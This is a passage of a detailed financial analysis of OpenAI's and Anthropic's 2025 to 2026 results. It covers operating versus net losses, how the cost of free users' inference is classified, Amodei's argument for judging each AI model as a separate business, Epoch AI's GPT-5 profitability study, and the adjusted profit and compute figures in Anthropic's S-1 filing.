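Some reports gave much bigger losses, of $60.4 billion or $38.5 billion. The $60.4 billion figure is OpenAI's net loss. It includes a non-cash loss of $41.55 billion from changes in the value of warrants and of investments that could convert into shares. Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, attributed this loss to OpenAI's change to a for-profit company that year. The $38.5 billion figure excludes the $21.8 billion of the net loss that OpenAI assigned to other holders of stakes in the business. Zitron said it was unclear what the larger part of that allocation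 meant. As with WeWork in 2019, the operating loss is the best starting point for judging OpenAI's results.

### Where the cost of free users went

The accounts don't separate paying users from free ones, but other reports allow a rough split. If OpenAI's compute margin averaged 61% in 2025, halfway between 52% and 70%, inference for paying users would have cost about $5.1 billion. Sacra put the cost of all inference at $8.4 billion, which leaves $3.3 billion for free users, close to PitchBook's figure of $2.9 billion.

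| 2025 | Cost, $ billion | Result, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | | 13.1 |
| Inference for paying users | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Inference for free users | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Sales, administration and other costs | 6.4 | −1.7 |
| Research and development | 19.2 | −20.9 |

The split between paying and free users could be wrong by more than a billion dollars either way. But on these figures OpenAI could pay for all its inference, including for free users, and still have $4.7 billion left. Sales, administration and the remaining costs of its products used up that money.

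It is less clear which line of the accounts includes inference for free users. Ars Technica's *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year* treated cost of revenue as mostly inference. Zitron argues that OpenAI put some inference under sales and marketing, which would make its gross margin look better. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI“57亿美元销售费用”，比可口可乐还多，可能把毛利率“做高”了*, he thinks $5.73 billion is far too much to spend on advertising and sales staff, since it exceeds Coca-Cola's annual marketing budget.

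He is probably right that OpenAI records some of its inference costs under sales and marketing. The $8.4 billion spent on inference is more than the whole $7.5 billion cost of revenue, so if both figures are accurate, at least $0.9 billion must be recorded elsewhere. Inference costs also quadrupled in 2025, while cost of revenue didn't quite triple and sales and marketing costs rose fivefold, as one would expect if OpenAI had started recording more of its inference as marketing.

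Counting free usage as a marketing expense also seems to be common practice. When the forum user simonw asked about it, the head of a company that sells inference replied that free usage "usually goes in sales and marketing", as a cost of winning customers. Another user reported seeing companies assign part of it to research when free users produce valuable data. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI counts free users' compute as inference in its estimate of what GPT-5 earned.

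The payments to Microsoft, however, suggest that free users' inference was not mostly a marketing expense. OpenAI paid Microsoft $6.05 billion under cost of revenue in 2025, but only $527 million under sales and marketing. If most of that inference was a marketing expense, other suppliers must have provided most of it. This is possible, but Microsoft was by far the largest supplier.

Zitron's earlier reporting doesn't settle the question. According to ForkLog, he put OpenAI's inference spending at $8.65 billion for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If that is right, OpenAI recorded a lot of inference outside cost of revenue. But the same reporting implied revenue of at least $4.33 billion for those months. To get from there to the audited total, OpenAI would have had to earn almost $9 billion in the last quarter, when its monthly revenue was only approaching $2 billion. *Credit Where Credit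 Is Due*, a blog post on the leak, argued that the audited accounts contradict Zitron's earlier claims that OpenAI's sales were inflated. His inference figure deserves some caution too.

Moving the cost of free users from one line to another wouldn't change the operating loss, but it could change the gross margin a lot. The accounts imply a gross margin of 43%. Adding the missing $0.9 billion of inference to the cost of revenue would reduce it to 36%. If OpenAI recorded all of PitchBook's $2.9 billion as marketing, moving it to the cost of revenue would reduce the margin to 20%.

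One can reasonably argue that free use is marketing, since it works like a free sample. That argument weakened in February 2026, when OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes the free tier as supported by advertising and commerce. Once a free user's conversation earns advertising revenue, the compute behind it is a cost of earning that revenue, just as it is for a subscriber. By August 2026, advertising was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, about a third of what PitchBook estimated free users had cost.

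### Was the true loss $8 billion?

After the leak, a person "familiar with the matter" told the Financial Times that OpenAI's true loss for 2025 was $8 billion. Prof G Media, a business newsletter, argued that the recurring loss could not have been less than the $21 billion operating loss, and concluded that somebody was either confused or lying.

A better explanation, from a reader of the newsletter, is that the $8 billion was probably a measure of cash, without share-based pay or depreciation. Investment firms routinely use such figures to see how long a company's money will last. The Decoder's figure for OpenAI's 2025 cash burn, about $8 billion, supports this explanation.

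The same confusion had arisen before. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected to spend $22 billion in 2025 and have a net loss of $9 billion. This was almost certainly a cash forecast as well, since OpenAI's projected cash burn for the year was also $9 billion at the time. The audited costs were $34 billion, or $2.60 per dollar of revenue rather than the $1.69 Fortune gave.

So both the $8 billion and the $21 billion can be correct, but the smaller figure is not a "true" loss. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year, and delaying payment reduces the cash a company uses but not its costs. ForkLog reported that OpenAI paid for much of its training with credits Microsoft provided as part of its investment. When the credits run out, OpenAI will need cash for the same work.

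The reader also doubted that training made up most of OpenAI's research costs. The payments to Microsoft were 55% of those costs, which suggests that compute was the largest part. But much of that compute may have gone to experiments rather than to training models that OpenAI released.

### The first three quarters of 2026

OpenAI's revenue grew in 2026, but so did its losses. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the figures for the second and third quarters, citing documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. The first-quarter loss comes from PitchBook.

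| 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Loss, $ billion | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | 7.0 | 122% |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 10.1 | 150% |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 10.9 | 109% |

Some reports, including *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), called the $10.9 billion an operating loss. It was an adjusted operating loss, which leaves out stock-based compensation. Citing the Journal, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) reported that this compensation was $2.6 billion in the third quarter. With it included, the loss was about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

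The first-quarter loss probably leaves out share-based pay as well. *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's cost of revenue and research came to $12.1 billion that quarter. Subtracting this from revenue gives a loss of $6.4 billion, so marketing and the head office could account for only $0.6 billion of the reported loss, though they averaged $1.8 billion a quarter in 2025. If all three figures exclude share-based pay, OpenAI lost $28 billion in nine months before counting that expense. In the whole of 2025, it lost $20.9 billion with that expense included.

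It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have made money in the third quarter without training costs. It planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, an average of $8 billion a quarter. If it spent $8 billion in the third quarter, it would have had an adjusted loss of about $2.9 billion without those costs. But it may have spent more, and if it spent $11 billion, it would have roughly broken even before stock-based compensation.

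Dina attributed the third quarter's growth partly to new models and "aggressive price cuts". Lower prices reduce the compute margin unless the cost of inference falls as quickly, so the 70% margin from October 2025 may be out of date. New models also make it harder to treat training as separate from the existing business, because if customers came for the new models, OpenAI needed the training to earn that revenue.

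OpenAI filed a draft prospectus confidentially on June 8, 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, but has not published one. It had been expected to list in September, but the date slipped to 2027 (Rolfes, 2026, *OpenAI*), and in mid-November the company was still preparing. Until the prospectus is public, investors have to rely on leaks for most of these figures. A published version would have to include audited accounts and reconcile any adjusted loss to the GAAP one. OpenAI might also have to explain to the SEC's staff why it counts free users' inference as marketing, if it does.

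## Counting each AI model as a separate business

Altman said OpenAI would be profitable if training costs were left out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has a better argument. He includes the cost of training each model but compares it with the revenue that model later earns. He explained this in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe.

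In his example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third.

| $ million | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result | Profit on last year's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
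| 2023 | 0 | 100 | −100 | |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | −800 | 100 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 | 1,000 |

The company loses more money every year, although each finished model has earned twice what it cost to train. Amodei compared this to founding a new, much more expensive company each year while the previous one is still bringing in money.

The losses look this bad partly because GAAP makes companies record research as an expense immediately. If the company could treat a model like the gym's treadmills and spread its cost over the period when the model earns money, it would report profits of $100 million in 2024 and $1 billion in 2025. It would also have a $10 billion asset on its books at the end of 2025, which it would have to write off if the third model failed. Amodei's method is therefore stricter than adding back all training costs, which would give higher profits of $200 million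 and $2 billion and leave no asset to write off.

### When the company makes money

Suppose each model costs *g* times as much as the one before and brings in *r* times its own cost the following year. If the last model cost *C*, the company receives *r* × *C* this year and spends *g* × *C* on the next model. The company's profit or loss for the year is *C* × (*r* − *g*).

A model makes money if *r* is more than 1, but the company makes money only if *r* is more than *g*. In Amodei's example *g* is 10 and *r* is 2, so the result for 2025 is $1 billion × (2 − 10), a loss of $8 billion. If the company had spent only $1 billion on its third model, it would have made a $1 billion profit that year.

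A company whose models all pay for themselves can still lose money for as long as its training costs grow fast enough. It can become profitable by slowing that growth, even if it earns no more from each model.

### If the next model fails

Suppose the third model, which cost $10 billion, earns nothing. The first two models made $1.1 billion between them, so the company has lost $8.9 billion by the end of 2025. The third model would have to bring in that much for investors to get their money back.

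Amodei expected training costs to rise until models could not get any larger, which would leave a very profitable business. But he acknowledged that models might stop improving before then, and a company would have spent a lot on a model that brought it nothing. He thought the business would return to its earlier size after that loss.

The damage from one failed model depends on how fast costs were growing. If each model costs *g* times as much as the one before it, and each successful model earns *r* times its cost, then the combined profit from a long series of successful models covers (*r* − 1) / (*g* − 1) of the cost of a next model that earns nothing. The table assumes that each successful model earns twice its cost (*r* = 2).

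| Each model costs | Company's result per $100 of revenue | Share of a failed model's cost covered by earlier profits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the last | −$400 | 11% |
| 4 times the last | −$100 | 33% |
| 2.5 times the last | −$25 | 67% |
| 1.5 times the last | $25 | 200% |

The company in the first row is betting mostly on its latest model, which costs far more than all the earlier ones together. Its record of profitable models is weak evidence that the next will succeed at ten times the cost. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (2026), an essay on Amodei's argument, similarly contends that customers would have to keep valuing each improvement enough to double the money spent on it.

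### Costs missing from the example

Amodei mentioned inference but assumed that the model would still make money after inference costs. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 gross margin at 40%, based on projections that The Information reported in December of that year. At that margin, $2 billion of revenue leaves $800 million after inference, so a model that cost $1 billion to train loses $200 million. A model that brings in twice its training cost needs a gross margin above 50% to make a profit.

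Amodei gave a later version that included inference on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. In it, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run for inference, and brings in $4 billion, so it makes $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion on the next model, so it loses $7 billion overall. Amodei said these numbers were only illustrative. They imply a gross margin of 75%, almost twice Anthropic's in 2025, and twice as much revenue per dollar of training as in his first example.

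Neither version mentions the pay of researchers and sales staff. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, including $4.6 billion on staff and $8.3 billion on compute for research and training.

A single model's cost is also hard to determine, because most research compute does not go into the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. For the final run of GPT-4.5, a large model from that period, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Multiplying these figures gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion, so even the highest estimate is less than a quarter of the total. Much of the rest went to experiments, failed runs and research that several models shared.

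Anthropic's final training runs seem to be cheap too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, that figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed, 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million. Reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently, so the true cost may be several times higher. A reply to the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have taken more operations than this. But Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, about 30 times the $140 million estimate.

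If a model's cost includes only its final training run, almost any popular model is hugely profitable. But most of the research budget is then not assigned to any model, even though the company still has to pay for it. Amodei compared AI to drug development, where revenue from successful drugs also has to cover the cost of the ones that fail. A fair version of his argument would divide all research spending among the models that reach customers.

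### Epoch AI's test on GPT-5

Epoch AI tried to do this for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, and replaced with GPT-5.2 on December 11. Epoch AI published the study in January 2026 and revised it in March, raising its estimate for inference and lowering its estimate for marketing.

OpenAI's revenue and costs were available only for the whole company, so Epoch AI counted everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including older models such as GPT-4o. It estimated revenue from reported monthly figures. It estimated inference costs, for both free and paying users, from OpenAI's estimated total for 2025, assuming that they rose in line with revenue. It assigned 40% of staff costs to running the models and the rest to research, matching its split of compute.

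| August 7 to December 11, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference and related computing | −4.3 |
| **Gross profit** | 1.8 |
| Staff | −1.2 |
| Sales and marketing, without free users' compute | −0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | −0.2 |
| **Result before research** | −0.1 |

OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs. Epoch AI estimated its gross margin at 30%, with a 90% chance that it was between 25% and 45%. After other non-research costs, the estimated margin was −5%, with a range of −30% to 10%. The main uncertainties were revenue, marketing costs and how much staff pay to count as research.

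These figures leave out a deal under which OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. Epoch AI treated this as a way of dividing profits between the two companies. That makes sense for judging AI models in general, but for OpenAI the payment was a cost. It would have been about $1.2 billion, or two-thirds of the gross profit.

Deciding what GPT-5 had cost to develop was harder. Epoch AI counted only OpenAI's research spending between the April release of an earlier model, o3, and the August launch of GPT-5, and estimated it at about $5.3 billion. GPT-5's gross profit covered about a third of that, and would have covered only about half even at a 45% margin.

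The $5.3 billion estimate has two errors that almost cancel out. Epoch AI assumed that 35% of the year's research spending fell in those months, but the share should be about 29% at the growth rate it used, 2.3-fold a year. But its $15 billion total for the year was too low. OpenAI's audited research cost for 2025 was $19.18 billion, and 29% of that is $5.5 billion.

The choice of months matters more. Work on earlier reasoning models such as o1 probably helped OpenAI build GPT-5, which would make the true cost higher. But some of the spending between April and August probably helped with later models, which would make it lower.

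Epoch AI also tried counting GPT-5.2 as part of the same model. This added about $2 billion of gross profit over three months and at least $2 billion of development costs, bringing the totals to about $4 billion of gross profit and more than $7 billion of costs. Epoch AI thought the combined model might break even with three more months of sales. At the latest rate of $700 million a month, earning the remaining $3 billion would take a little over four months, provided OpenAI spent nothing more on improving the model.

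The result looks better when related models are counted as one, because they share research. It still doesn't support Amodei's claim for OpenAI in 2025, since neither GPT-5 alone nor the larger group had paid for itself by March 2026. Even an unprofitable model can attract customers and help a company raise money for the next one, so Epoch AI did not conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment.

### How much of the loss comes from growth

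Amodei argues that models earn back their cost, and that companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. The formula can separate the effect of growth from the effect of models that don't earn enough.

At the same growth rate, OpenAI would have spent about $7.8 billion on research while GPT-5 was its main model, 1.5 times the $5.3 billion it spent before the launch. That exceeds its gross profit of $1.8 billion by $6.0 billion. If GPT-5 had earned back exactly what it cost, the gap would have been $2.5 billion. On these figures, growth accounts for about two-fifths of the gap, and the rest arises because GPT-5 earned less than it cost.

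Comparing whole years, as Amodei does, makes growth look more important. OpenAI's audited accounts show that it spent $7.81 billion on research in 2024 and made $5.57 billion of gross profit in 2025, a return of 0.7. Its research spending in 2025 was 2.5 times the 2024 figure. That spending exceeded the year's gross profit by $13.6 billion, and $11.4 billion of the gap came from the increase in research spending.

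The second calculation is probably too favorable to Amodei's argument. It credits all of 2025's gross profit to research from 2024, although OpenAI developed GPT-5 and started selling it within 2025. On the other hand, it doesn't count any profit from 2024 research after 2025, and some of that research was probably still useful in 2026. Both calculations also leave out sales and administration, which cost OpenAI more than its gross profit in 2025.

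### How long a model keeps earning

GPT-5 would have needed about a year to repay $5.3 billion at the rate it was earning, but it was OpenAI's main model for only four months. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's underlying model within three months. Collison had suggested to Amodei that models earn back their cost in nine to twelve months, but Amodei did not want to make any specific claim.

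Free competitors limit how long a developer can charge high prices. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its users pay for computing but not for the developer's research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. Patents usually protect a drug company from cheap copies for years, so Amodei's comparison with drug development is too favorable on this point.

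But a model doesn't stop bringing in money when a better one appears. Businesses may have built products around it or signed long contracts, and Epoch AI expected sales to businesses to be more stable than sales to consumers. OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o alongside GPT-5. So although four months is a good estimate of how long GPT-5 was OpenAI's best product, it probably brought in money for longer.

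OpenAI also keeps many of its customers when it changes models. A subscriber who joined for GPT-5 and stayed for GPT-5.2 brought in money for both models, but OpenAI had to win that customer only once. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier.

This makes the companies' prospects look better than GPT-5's results alone suggest. It also weakens the case for treating each model as a separate business, because customers might not have stayed if OpenAI had stopped improving its models. The best measure of a new model's return would be the difference between the company's profit with the model and without it, which can't be calculated from any set of accounts. For GPT-5, that difference could be larger than its gross profit if OpenAI would otherwise have lost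 customers to Google, or smaller if many people would have kept using GPT-4o.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Amodei gave his later example, objected that a company that stopped training would make money for perhaps two months and then lose its margins. Amodei also said that a company that only served its current models would fall behind and have no demand.

### Whether training costs are still multiplying

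Training costs have recently grown much more slowly than the tenfold a year in Amodei's examples. The measures below cover different things, but all are lower.

According to Epoch AI, the number of operations used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (likely between fourfold and sixfold). The cost of training has probably grown more slowly, because newer chips do more operations per dollar. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the growth in total compute spending, which includes inference. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

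| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of a model in Amodei's examples | 10 times |
| Operations used to train leading models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 times |
| OpenAI's research costs, 2024 to 2025 | 2.5 times |
| OpenAI's planned training costs, 2026 to 2027 | 2 times |

When costs grow more slowly, a model does not have to earn as much for the company to make a profit, and one failure does less damage. If OpenAI's costs double each year, each year's research has to bring in a little more than twice its cost, after inference and other expenses, for the company to make a profit. By the yearly calculation above, 2024's research brought in only 0.7 times its cost, even before subtracting sales and administration.

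That return can rise, though. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* (2026) argued that a company that makes money on each customer can recover even very high fixed costs by growing. OpenAI's 2025 results provide some evidence for this. Gross profit rose fivefold while research costs rose 2.5-fold, so gross profit covered 29% of research costs, up from 13% in 2024. One reader replied that this comparison leaves out sales and marketing costs, which also rose fivefold.

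As with the gym chain's head office, growth can cover OpenAI's research only if gross profit keeps rising faster than research costs. By You and Bye's count, Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute spending, rising from $1 billion to $9 billion a year during 2025 and then more than tripling in three months.

### If training costs stop rising

Amodei expects training costs to level off eventually. In February 2026 he said the industry's compute was about tripling each year, and that AI might raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year. Compute can't grow at its current rate for long without using up everything the economy produces.

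He gave an example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on inference and half on training. The inference supports $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. In the formula, *r* is 2 and *g* is now 1, because each model costs the same as the last. The company's profit equals the profit on each model.

Patel asked why a company would stop at half if more training gave it a better model. Amodei answered that each extra dollar of training improves a model less than the last, so at some point the money is better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. He also thought that three or four developers would survive and that competition among so few would not push profits to zero. He expected entering the market to be too expensive for most rivals, and he expected customers to see real differences between the models. He compared this to cloud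 computing, where a few large companies make steady profits selling services that he considers more alike than AI models.

The company in this example spends $50 billion on training new models every year because it would otherwise lose its customers. Its profit before training would be $100 billion, twice what it really earned. Leaving out training would therefore overstate its profit every year, even if Amodei is right about the industry's future.

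He also explained why a company with profitable models might still have bad years. Companies have to order compute a year or two ahead, before they know how much customers will want. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute for one year and brought in only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. So Anthropic was ordering less, he said, and accepting that it might not be able to serve everyone.

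A smaller forecasting mistake would be hard to see in profit before training. Suppose the $100 billion company has revenue of only $90 billion instead of $150 billion. Serving customers takes $30 billion of compute, and the company uses the other $70 billion for training. It loses $10 billion, but its profit before training is $60 billion. That figure leaves out the extra $20 billion of training cost that comes from ordering too much compute.

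## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus: what its adjusted profit leaves out

In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected its first quarterly operating profit, $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which collected the public record on the company's finances, warned that no auditor had checked any of it.

Anthropic was still private, so it didn't have to explain publicly how it calculated the profit. Fortune (2026), citing documents seen by Bloomberg, reported that by August Anthropic was telling investors about "positive adjusted operating income". Training costs were an obvious candidate for exclusion, because Anthropic had shown investors its profit with and without them. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, also reported an 80% margin that left out training.

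According to Augment Pulse, Ed Zitron, the critic who had published OpenAI's accounts, argued that the projected profit reflected favorable accounting for compute costs. The blogger John Gruber linked to Zitron's article in late September. In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, Gruber (2026) wrote that Anthropic was feeding the press stories of profits calculated by methods it would not define, and that the company would never make such claims in writing.

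Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public four weeks later, on October 26, and an amendment on November 2 added third-quarter results. Anthropic made a GAAP operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, well above the leaked projection.

Judging by the filing, the $559 million second-quarter profit that Anthropic projected in May was probably close to ordinary operating income, unless the forecast was extremely cautious. Adjusted profit for the quarter was about $2.2 billion, four times the projection. Revenue was only $0.7 billion higher than projected, which could explain $0.4 billion of the extra profit but not all $1.6 billion.

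### From an $80.7 billion loss to a $1.6 billion profit

The table shows how Anthropic's net loss reached almost five times its revenue in the first half of 2026. Revenue and the two losses come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the compute expense from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), and the two fair-value charges from *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The other lines come from subtraction, and rounding makes some totals slightly off.

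| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −8.9 |
| Other operating costs | −8.0 |
| **Operating loss** | −0.7 |
| Revalued convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.4 |
| Other fair-value expense | −8.8 |
| Interest and other items | 1.1 |
| **Net loss** | −80.7 |

Convertible notes are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares its lenders could claim became more valuable, and under GAAP Anthropic had to record that increase as a loss. It paid no cash, but its existing shareholders did give something up, because the lenders would get shares for less than they were worth. The charge is unrelated to whether customers pay enough to cover Anthropic's costs, and it should end once the lenders have converted their notes.

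Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $42 billion, but Parekh, citing The Information, put it at $7.7 billion without the charge for the notes. As with OpenAI, the operating loss is a better starting point than the net loss.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half. It added back about $2.3 billion of costs to arrive at an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. Its adjusted margin a year earlier was −159%.

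### Training costs stay in

Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions, according to Sacra's *Anthropic* and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Neither source lists training costs as an exclusion.

The amounts in the filing support this. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, almost four times the $2.3 billion in add-backs, so Anthropic cannot have excluded all of its compute costs. It is very unlikely to have excluded even just its training costs. Training cost $4.1 billion in 2025, or about $2 billion per half-year, and Anthropic's total compute bill for the first half of 2026 was larger than for all of 2025. The $2.3 billion also has to include stock-based compensation.

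If the 80% margin applied to the whole half-year, serving customers cost at most $3.3 billion, which leaves at least $5.7 billion of compute spending for training and other work. That is more than twice everything Anthropic added back, so the adjusted profit did not leave out training costs.

If Anthropic had excluded that $5.7 billion too, it could have reported an adjusted profit of about $7.3 billion, or 45% of revenue. Its measure is also stricter than Amodei's model-by-model argument, because it subtracts the cost of training the next model from this quarter's sales.

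Excluding these two non-cash costs probably made the SEC's review easier, because the staff's best-known warning is about excluding cash expenses. Adding back training costs would have been harder to defend.

### The third quarter

Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, but Anthropic returned to an operating loss. In the table, the first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures, and the adjusted results for the second and third quarters are calculated from rounded margins.

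| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating result under GAAP | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Added back | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Adjusted operating income | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted margin | −12% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the $567 million loss. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it books years ahead. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity.

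The donations explain the swing from profit to loss better than short-term compute, the cause given in Rijo's headline. Without the donations, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. Compute took a larger share of revenue, but stock-based compensation and other costs took a smaller one.

Anthropic would have broken even despite the donations if the expensive compute had cost 11% less. The company expects to replace that compute with cheaper long-term capacity, so it could have called the extra cost temporary and added it back to adjusted profit. It left the cost in, and its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%.

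Investors had already heard a lower figure for adjusted profit. In October, Bloomberg reported an adjusted margin of 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That implies a profit of about $1.8 billion, $0.7 billion less than in the amendment. Revenue in the amendment was about $0.2 billion higher, but even if all of that was profit, roughly $0.5 billion of the difference remains unexplained.

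The early estimate may have counted part of the donation matching as an ordinary cost. It can't have counted all of it, because subtracting the full $2.0 billion from the final figure gives a margin of only 3%. Anthropic may also have overestimated other costs before it closed its books. The difference is still unexplained, so it would be wrong to treat the rise from 11% to 15% as an improvement in the business.

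### Whether the excluded costs will recur

Stock-based compensation clearly recurs. Anthropic added back about $1.1 billion in the first quarter, about $1.2 billion in the second, and about $1.1 billion in the third, excluding donation matching. Some of the amounts in the first two quarters may be charitable gifts, but most are probably pay.

This add-back, however, fell from about 23% of revenue in the first quarter to 7% in the third. At the current rate, stock-based compensation would total about $4.4 billion a year, or 0.3% of the company's value when it went public, so it dilutes existing shareholders only slightly. The expense may jump in the first results after the listing, as it did at Uber.

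The charge for matching employees' donations is harder to predict. It depends on how much employees give and presumably on the value of Anthropic's shares, and both could rise now that the shares trade. No earlier quarter in 2026 had a charge of that size. An investor might reasonably leave it out of a forecast for the next quarter, but assuming that the company will never match large donations again would be optimistic.

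Under GAAP, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Leaving out the third-quarter donations turns that loss into a profit of $0.7 billion, and leaving out stock-based compensation as well raises the profit to about $4.2 billion.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic also publishes a ratio it calls "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by compute and infrastructure expense. It fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third.

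| Quarter | Compute efficiency | Left from $100 of revenue after compute |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.40 | −$151 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about 0.7 | about −$45 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | $28 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.08 | $52 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1.72 | $42 |

This ratio is a much stricter measure than OpenAI's compute margin, which counts only the cost of running models for paying users. Anthropic's expense also covers training, so, as Sacra points out, the ratio can't be used to work out a gross margin. A low ratio could mean that Anthropic serves its customers inefficiently or is spending heavily on its next model.

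Lower prices explain only a small part of the ratio's fall. Nolan reported that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without those reductions, the same usage would have produced a third-quarter ratio of about 1.78.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would make Anthropic look better, because the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts the full price of some of these sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that neither approach is necessarily wrong.

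Suppose a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud provider that keeps $20, and the work takes $50 of compute. The ratio of revenue to compute cost is 2.0 if Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and 1.6 if it counts only its $80 share, but the profit is the same. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic counted all of those sales in full and the providers kept 20%, the third-quarter ratio would fall from 1.72 to about 1.57 under OpenAI's method, which counts only the share the company keeps.

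The 20% is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't publish the share. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) criticized the company for not disclosing how much it earns through each provider or how much it pays each one, and they wanted the SEC to ask for more. Their complaint is fair, since the same three companies invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and use them. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on partners that profit from its spending.

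### Cash flow

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026 and $6.6 billion in the first nine months. In the first nine months of 2025, they used about $2 billion.

The non-cash costs account for $1.6 billion of the gap between the first-half operating loss and the positive cash flow, and interest and other income may account for another $1.1 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion probably came from depreciation and the timing of payments, such as customers paying in advance.

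The company also spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, so that cost already appears in its operating results. It had no investment spending comparable to WeWork's, whose 2017 cash flow looked healthy only if you left out the $1.5 billion it spent on construction and other investments.

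That will change under a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which the company will equip data centers that its partners run. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company has agreed to five-year leases with $125.2 billion of payments, excluding interest.

If accountants treat these leases as purchases, Anthropic will record the equipment's cost as depreciation and interest instead of rent. Adjusted operating income, unlike EBITDA, would still count the depreciation, but it would leave out the interest. If all the leases began at once, the interest would be about $7 billion in the first year at an assumed rate of 6%, more than twice what Anthropic added back in the third quarter. Operating cash flow would also look better, because repayments on such leases count as financing.

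### Between $518 billion and $895 billion of commitments

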